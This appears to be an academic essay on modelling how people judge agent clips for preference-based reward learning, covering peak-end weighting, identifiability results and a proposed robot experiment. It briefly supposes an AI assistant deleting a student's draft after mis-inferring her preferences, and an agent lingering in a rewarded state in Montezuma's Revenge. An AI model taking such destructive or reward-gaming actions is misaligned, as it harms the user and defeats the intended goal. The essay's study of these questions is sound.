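Here $r_t$ is what step $t$ is worth to the viewer, $w_t$ is how heavily it counts in her judgement, and $V(s)$ is the reward she expects from state $s$ onward. The number $b$ sets how much credit she gives for where the clip ends, and $k$ sets how much she subtracts for a good start. Nobody has published this formula as a model of human judgement. It serves only to compare the published models, each of which corresponds to a choice of weights.

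| Model | Step weights $w_t$ | $b$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (partial return) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | $1/T$ | 0 | 0 |
| Peak-end rule | ½ for the peak, ½ for the last step, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret with its sign reversed, if chance plays no part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit in the delivery game | 1 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

The table makes the models look more alike than they are. Under the peak-end rule, the weights depend on the steps' values, because finding the step that gets the extra weight requires knowing what every step is worth. $V$ also means the viewer's own forecast in bootstrapped return, which may be wrong, but the correct value under optimal play in regret.

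When outcomes are uncertain, regret needs another term for the agent's *luck*, which is how much better things turned out than its actions gave reason to expect. Subtracting luck from the change in expected return gives the negative of regret. The driver who ran a red light unharmed saved 0.2, but he had a 1% chance of losing 100, so his luck was 1 and he scores −0.8. A viewer with outcome bias would subtract only some of the luck. If she subtracted half, he would score −0.3, which is still worse than stopping at the light.

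### How weights and values hide each other

Suppose a robot has to lift a cup, carry it across a room and set it down, and people's choices imply that setting it down gently adds 6 to a clip's overall score. People might value gentleness at 6 and weight every step equally, or value it at 2 and weight the last step three times as heavily as the others. Because the robot always sets the cup down last, both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more comparisons would not distinguish them.

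The robot should behave differently in the two cases. Suppose the only route that guarantees a gentle finish gets in everyone's way, which carries a penalty of 4. The robot should take that route if gentleness is worth 6 but not if it is worth 2.

To distinguish the two accounts, researchers have to vary when the event occurs in the clip. For example, they could show clips in which the robot sets the cup down halfway through and then does something else. This is impossible for some tasks, such as a backflip, where the landing has to come after the takeoff.

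Weights that depend on intensity are harder to detect. If a viewer gives triple weight to any step worth less than −5, such as a bad collision, her overall judgement is still a sum, and no comparison of clips can distinguish her from someone who finds those steps three times as unpleasant. A true peak effect can be detected, because which step is the peak depends on the other steps in the clip. A second collision in the middle of a clip, no worse than the first, changes the judgement of a viewer who adds up the steps but not of one who judges by the peak and the end.

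When $b$ and $k$ are equal, the two terms in $V$ equal the sum of $b\,[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)]$ over the steps, because the values in between cancel. A viewer who looks ahead in this way therefore makes the same choices as one who only adds up what she sees but likes progress for its own sake.

### Measuring the steps separately

Psychologists avoided much of this difficulty by measuring the step values separately, as Lim and colleagues did with their pictures. Once the step values are known, finding the weights is an ordinary regression problem.

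For clips of an agent, the closest equivalent would be to cut runs into fragments, each just long enough to show one recognisable event, and have the people who will compare whole clips rate the fragments first. Viewers could instead move a slider while they watch a complete run. The slider is quicker and keeps every moment in context, but the context also lets viewers react to what they expect to happen. If a car is heading for a wall, most viewers will probably lower the slider before the crash, so the reading mixes $r_t$ with $V$. Isolated fragments reduce this problem but don't remove it, since viewers can anticipate a crash from two seconds of a car near a wall. Researchers could measure the forecast separately by stopping the clip and asking viewers how well the rest of the run will go.

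Ratings are also noisy. When the men in Lim and colleagues' study rated the same pictures a week apart, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.75. The researchers used the mean of the two ratings, which by a standard formula should have a reliability of about 0.85. The remaining error affects the peak more than the average, because errors partly cancel out in an average, while the highest of several noisy ratings is likely to be one that was too high. This could explain part of why the average beat the peak-end rule in that study.

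Teaching people the rewards, as in the delivery game, provides exact step values, but they are the experimenters' values and not the participants' own.

### What behaviour cannot show

Step ratings are useful because they are a different kind of evidence from choices. Without such evidence, or an assumption in its place, a person's preferences can't be inferred from her behaviour, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including her mistakes. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because for any reward function one can define a planner that ignores it and still produces the behaviour.

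More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the program knows what the person would do in every situation. The program can't guard against a large loss either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, all she wants at each moment is to do exactly what she does. Sensible explanations also have opposites of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse of everything and gets every decision backwards.

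Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns actions, but it applies equally to comparisons. A viewer who picks idle-idle-good over good-good-idle may value good steps and judge clips by their peak and end. She may have opinions about whole clips but none about steps. Or she may hate good steps and always pick the clip she likes less. Nobody takes the last possibility seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is because people share *normative assumptions*, which they can't have learned from observation alone, about what others plausibly want and how they plausibly go wrong.

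The part of the argument about simplicity is open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is much longer. Human motives are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the sensible explanation may still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument also seems too broad, because a "law" that lists everything that happens would explain the history of the universe just as simply, and few people conclude from this that physicists should stop preferring simple theories.

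Even so, an explanation and its opposite are about equally long, so length can't decide between them. An absurd explanation can also predict a viewer's choices perfectly well but be useless for training an agent.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a program has to assume about how people plan. Simulated people, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, moved around small grids, and a neural network had to learn both their rewards and their way of planning. When the network started out as a nearly optimal planner, an agent acting on the inferred rewards collected about 86% of the greatest possible reward. Without that starting point, the agent collected about 3%. In another version, the network used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the simulated people planned, then inferred the rewards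 in 1,000 other tasks, and the agent collected about 90%.

These are modest assumptions, and step ratings resemble the known rewards in the last version. But learning the planner led to less reward when the simulated people acted optimally. An exact model of planning led to 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that programs need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

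The form of people's errors also matters. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper, considers people who are still working out how to act well. A program that assumes only that their average losses shrink towards zero can generally learn only which action they prefer in each state. Assuming that they follow the Boltzmann model lets the program bound its error on the whole reward function.

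Researchers can also try to expose a bias by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. If two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time but she notices only half the successes, she will choose just like an accurate user whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time, so nobody who sees only the choices can tell the two users apart. Confirmation bias is easier to expose. If a user already believes strongly in an option and discounts its failures, researchers can reveal the bias by making the option fail enough times in a row, because an accurate user would abandon it.

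The equivalent for clips would be to show a viewer her favourite robot failing repeatedly. But we would learn nothing from this about a user who misses half the successes, since she sees every failure correctly. The method also works only because Biechy and colleagues allow just two kinds of user, whereas a real person who sticks with a failing option may simply like it.

### Mistakes and tastes

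Suppose researchers established that people judge a robot's runs mostly by the average, with some extra weight on the peak and the end. They would still have to decide whether the robot should cater to that extra weight or ignore it.

Shah and colleagues give an example of how assuming the wrong bias can lead a program to infer the wrong preference. A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but she underestimates the work and misses the deadline after many late nights. A program that attributes her behaviour to a love of short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and an AI assistant might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

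In the 1990s, Kahneman held that judgments of pleasure and pain are mistaken when they depart from the total of what was felt moment by moment. In the cold-water experiment, the extra half minute hurt regardless of how the students remembered it. On this view, memory is a poor record of an experience whose value was already settled. Memories also have later effects, as when a gentler ending made patients more likely to return for another colonoscopy. Kahneman's approach can include these effects by adding the later moments to the total.

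The philosopher David Velleman denies that the value of a life is the sum of its momentary well-being. His essay "Well-Being and Time" (1991) compares a life that begins badly and improves with one that begins well and declines, where both contain the same amount of momentary well-being. Most people would call the first life better. Velleman agrees because he thinks later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, not because later years count for more. For example, two people may each have ten equally unhappy years of marriage. One divorces and becomes happy with a new partner. The other becomes happy with the same partner after they work through their problems. The second person can regard the bad years as the foundation of the good ones, while the first may regard them as a waste.

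If Velleman is right, changing the weights $w_t$ won't fix the sum, because the bad years come first in both marriages. The value of a step would have to depend on its connection with other steps. For example, a child might have two lessons with a robot tutor, and in each be frustrated for ten minutes and then happy for ten. In one lesson, the struggle leads her to understand fractions. In the other, the robot switches to an easy game. A parent could prefer the first lesson without misremembering either one.

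Velleman was writing about human lives, and nothing goes well or badly for the robot. His argument seems most relevant when the person's purpose connects the events, as in teaching or repairing something they broke. Kahneman's argument fits cases where someone simply undergoes an experience, such as a taxi ride. Kahneman later changed his position partly, and wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want, even though it can't rely on their memories alone.

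The choice between these views changes what the agent should learn to do. Take a viewer who judges by the peak-end rule and therefore prefers clip B (0, 0, 6, 4) to clip A (3, 3, 3, 3):

| If her departure from the sum is | The agent should maximise | Better clip |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | The sum of the step values, estimated with a model that allows for her mistake | A |
| What she values | The peak-end score | B |
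| A response to how the events are connected | Step values that depend on earlier events | Depends on what happens in the clips |

The terms in $V$ need different treatment because they usually express a forecast of future reward. An agent that learns from whole episodes will receive that reward anyway. If the program also rewarded it for being in a promising state, the agent might stay there, as one did at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The program should therefore estimate $b$ and $k$ to interpret people's answers, but drop both terms when it trains the agent. This would be wrong for a viewer who enjoys progress for its own sake, but her choices can look the same as those of a viewer who is forecasting.

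Researchers need a rule for telling mistakes from tastes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that any such rule will be partly an assumption. A reasonable rule is to call a weight a mistake if it disappears when the viewer can see the whole run at once, or when she reconsiders after looking at her own step ratings. A peak-end bias that disappears when people see a graph would then count as a mistake.

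However, this rule isn't neutral. A graph of the tutor's lesson would hide the connection between the child's struggle and her success. Second thoughts can also depend on who prompts them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational. Even if people agreed on a rule, researchers would still have to measure the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The extra weight people give to endings may vary just as much between a taxi ride and a backflip.

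### Requirements that conflict

A good model has to predict the choices of people whose answers weren't used to fit it. Flexible models have an advantage here, but reproducing people's behaviour isn't enough if the aim is to learn what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) draws the same distinction for people who discount the future non-exponentially.

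The program must also be able to recover the model's parameters from a realistic amount of data. Bewley and Lecue consider it reasonable to ask for 600 comparisons per task, about an hour's work at ten a minute. If the step values are known, this is plenty for estimating a single weight, such as $\lambda$, the peak-end score's share in a mixture with the average. A viewer picks clip A over clip B 62% of the time if $\lambda=0$ and 44% if $\lambda=0.3$. About 55 independent answers would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the program has to learn the step values from the same answers, it may fit them equally well with either value of $\lambda$.

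A more general model needs more data but is safer when we are unsure how people judge. Marklund and Van Roy argue that a program that assumes bootstrapped return will learn the right reward function even if people judge by partial return. The same holds if they judge by regret, as long as they and the program share correct beliefs about the world. But if people judge by bootstrapped return, assuming partial return or regret can lead to the wrong reward function. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, the program needed about 15,000 comparisons, which would take about 25 hours at Bewley and Lecue's rate.

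The step values should also stay the same when the display changes. A collision should be as bad on a loop as in a single showing, even if it counts for less in the overall judgement. The weights should be allowed to differ, because a loop or a graph changes what people remember. With shared step values, researchers can estimate how much more the ending counts on one display than on another, but they still have to assume which display, if any, gives people the right weights.

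Finally, the model must be practical for training an agent. A model in which any event can change the meaning of any other might describe the parent's view of the tutor very well, but the agent would have to keep track of a lot of history. The agent can still learn from the plain sum if the unusual weights are mistakes, but it has to track the connections between events if they are part of what people want.

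### An experiment to separate the models

Lim and colleagues used separate ratings of each step, while the delivery game study used comparisons of an agent's behaviour. A decisive experiment would combine both kinds of data.

Suppose the agent is a simulated robot that serves drinks. Researchers make three-second fragments that each show one event, such as pouring neatly, spilling a drink or bumping into a chair. They design the simulation so that most events can happen in any order. Participants rate each fragment separately on two different days. The researchers then use each person's ratings to assemble longer clips for which the models make different predictions, and participants compare these clips. Lim and colleagues similarly used each man's ratings to build series that rose, fell, zigzagged or peaked at a particular position.

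The table shows some useful pairs of clips and which clip each model favours. The numbers are the participant's step ratings, centred on a neutral point. In the first four rows, all clips start and end in equally promising situations.

| What the pair tests | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Sum | Average | Peak-end | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Tie | Tie | 1 | Tie | Tie |
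| Length | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Extremes | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 6, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Repetition | 2, −6, 2, 2 | −6, −6, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | Tie | 1 | 1 |
| Future | 2, 2, 2, 2, ends well placed | 2, 2, 2, 2, ends badly placed | Tie | Tie | Tie | 1 | 1 |
| Head start | 2, 2, 2, 2, starts well placed | 2, 2, 2, 2, starts badly placed | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie | 2 |

Other pairs could test whether the peak and the end have equal weight. The clips 6, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 2, 2, 3 have the same sum, average and peak-end score, so a consistent preference between them would suggest that the weights differ. To measure $V$, the researchers would stop some clips and ask participants how well they expect the robot to do next.

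One group would watch the two clips in each pair once, one after the other. A second group would watch them side by side on a loop, and a third would see each clip as a strip of still pictures. Clips would contain 4, 12 or 40 fragments, so the longest would last two minutes. Everyone would answer the same question, because the wording can change how people judge.

Some pairs should appear twice, to show how predictable people are. If participants give the same answer both times for 80% of the repeated pairs, and are equally consistent on every pair, even a perfect model can predict only about 89% of their answers. The researchers should fit the weights to one set of people and test them on others, using the new people's step ratings but none of their comparisons. They should also fit a flexible neural network to the same data. If it predicted new people's choices much better than any version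 of the formula, the formula would be missing something important.

People's preferences might depend on the connections between events that Velleman describes. Researchers could test this by showing participants one robot that spills a drink and wipes it up, and another that spills a drink but wipes up an old stain instead. If participants rate the two kinds of wiping equally in isolation, and the rooms end up equally clean, a preference for the first robot would be hard to explain by any weighting of separate steps.

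After the comparisons, participants would see their ratings for both clips and could change their answers. If the ending counted double in clips shown once but not in the picture strips, and most people changed their answers after seeing the ratings, that would be a good reason to correct for the extra weight. If they kept their answers, the case for training the robot to finish well would be stronger.

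Rating fragments for two days might teach people to think in separate steps, which would favour the sum and the average. Half the participants should therefore do the comparisons before the ratings.
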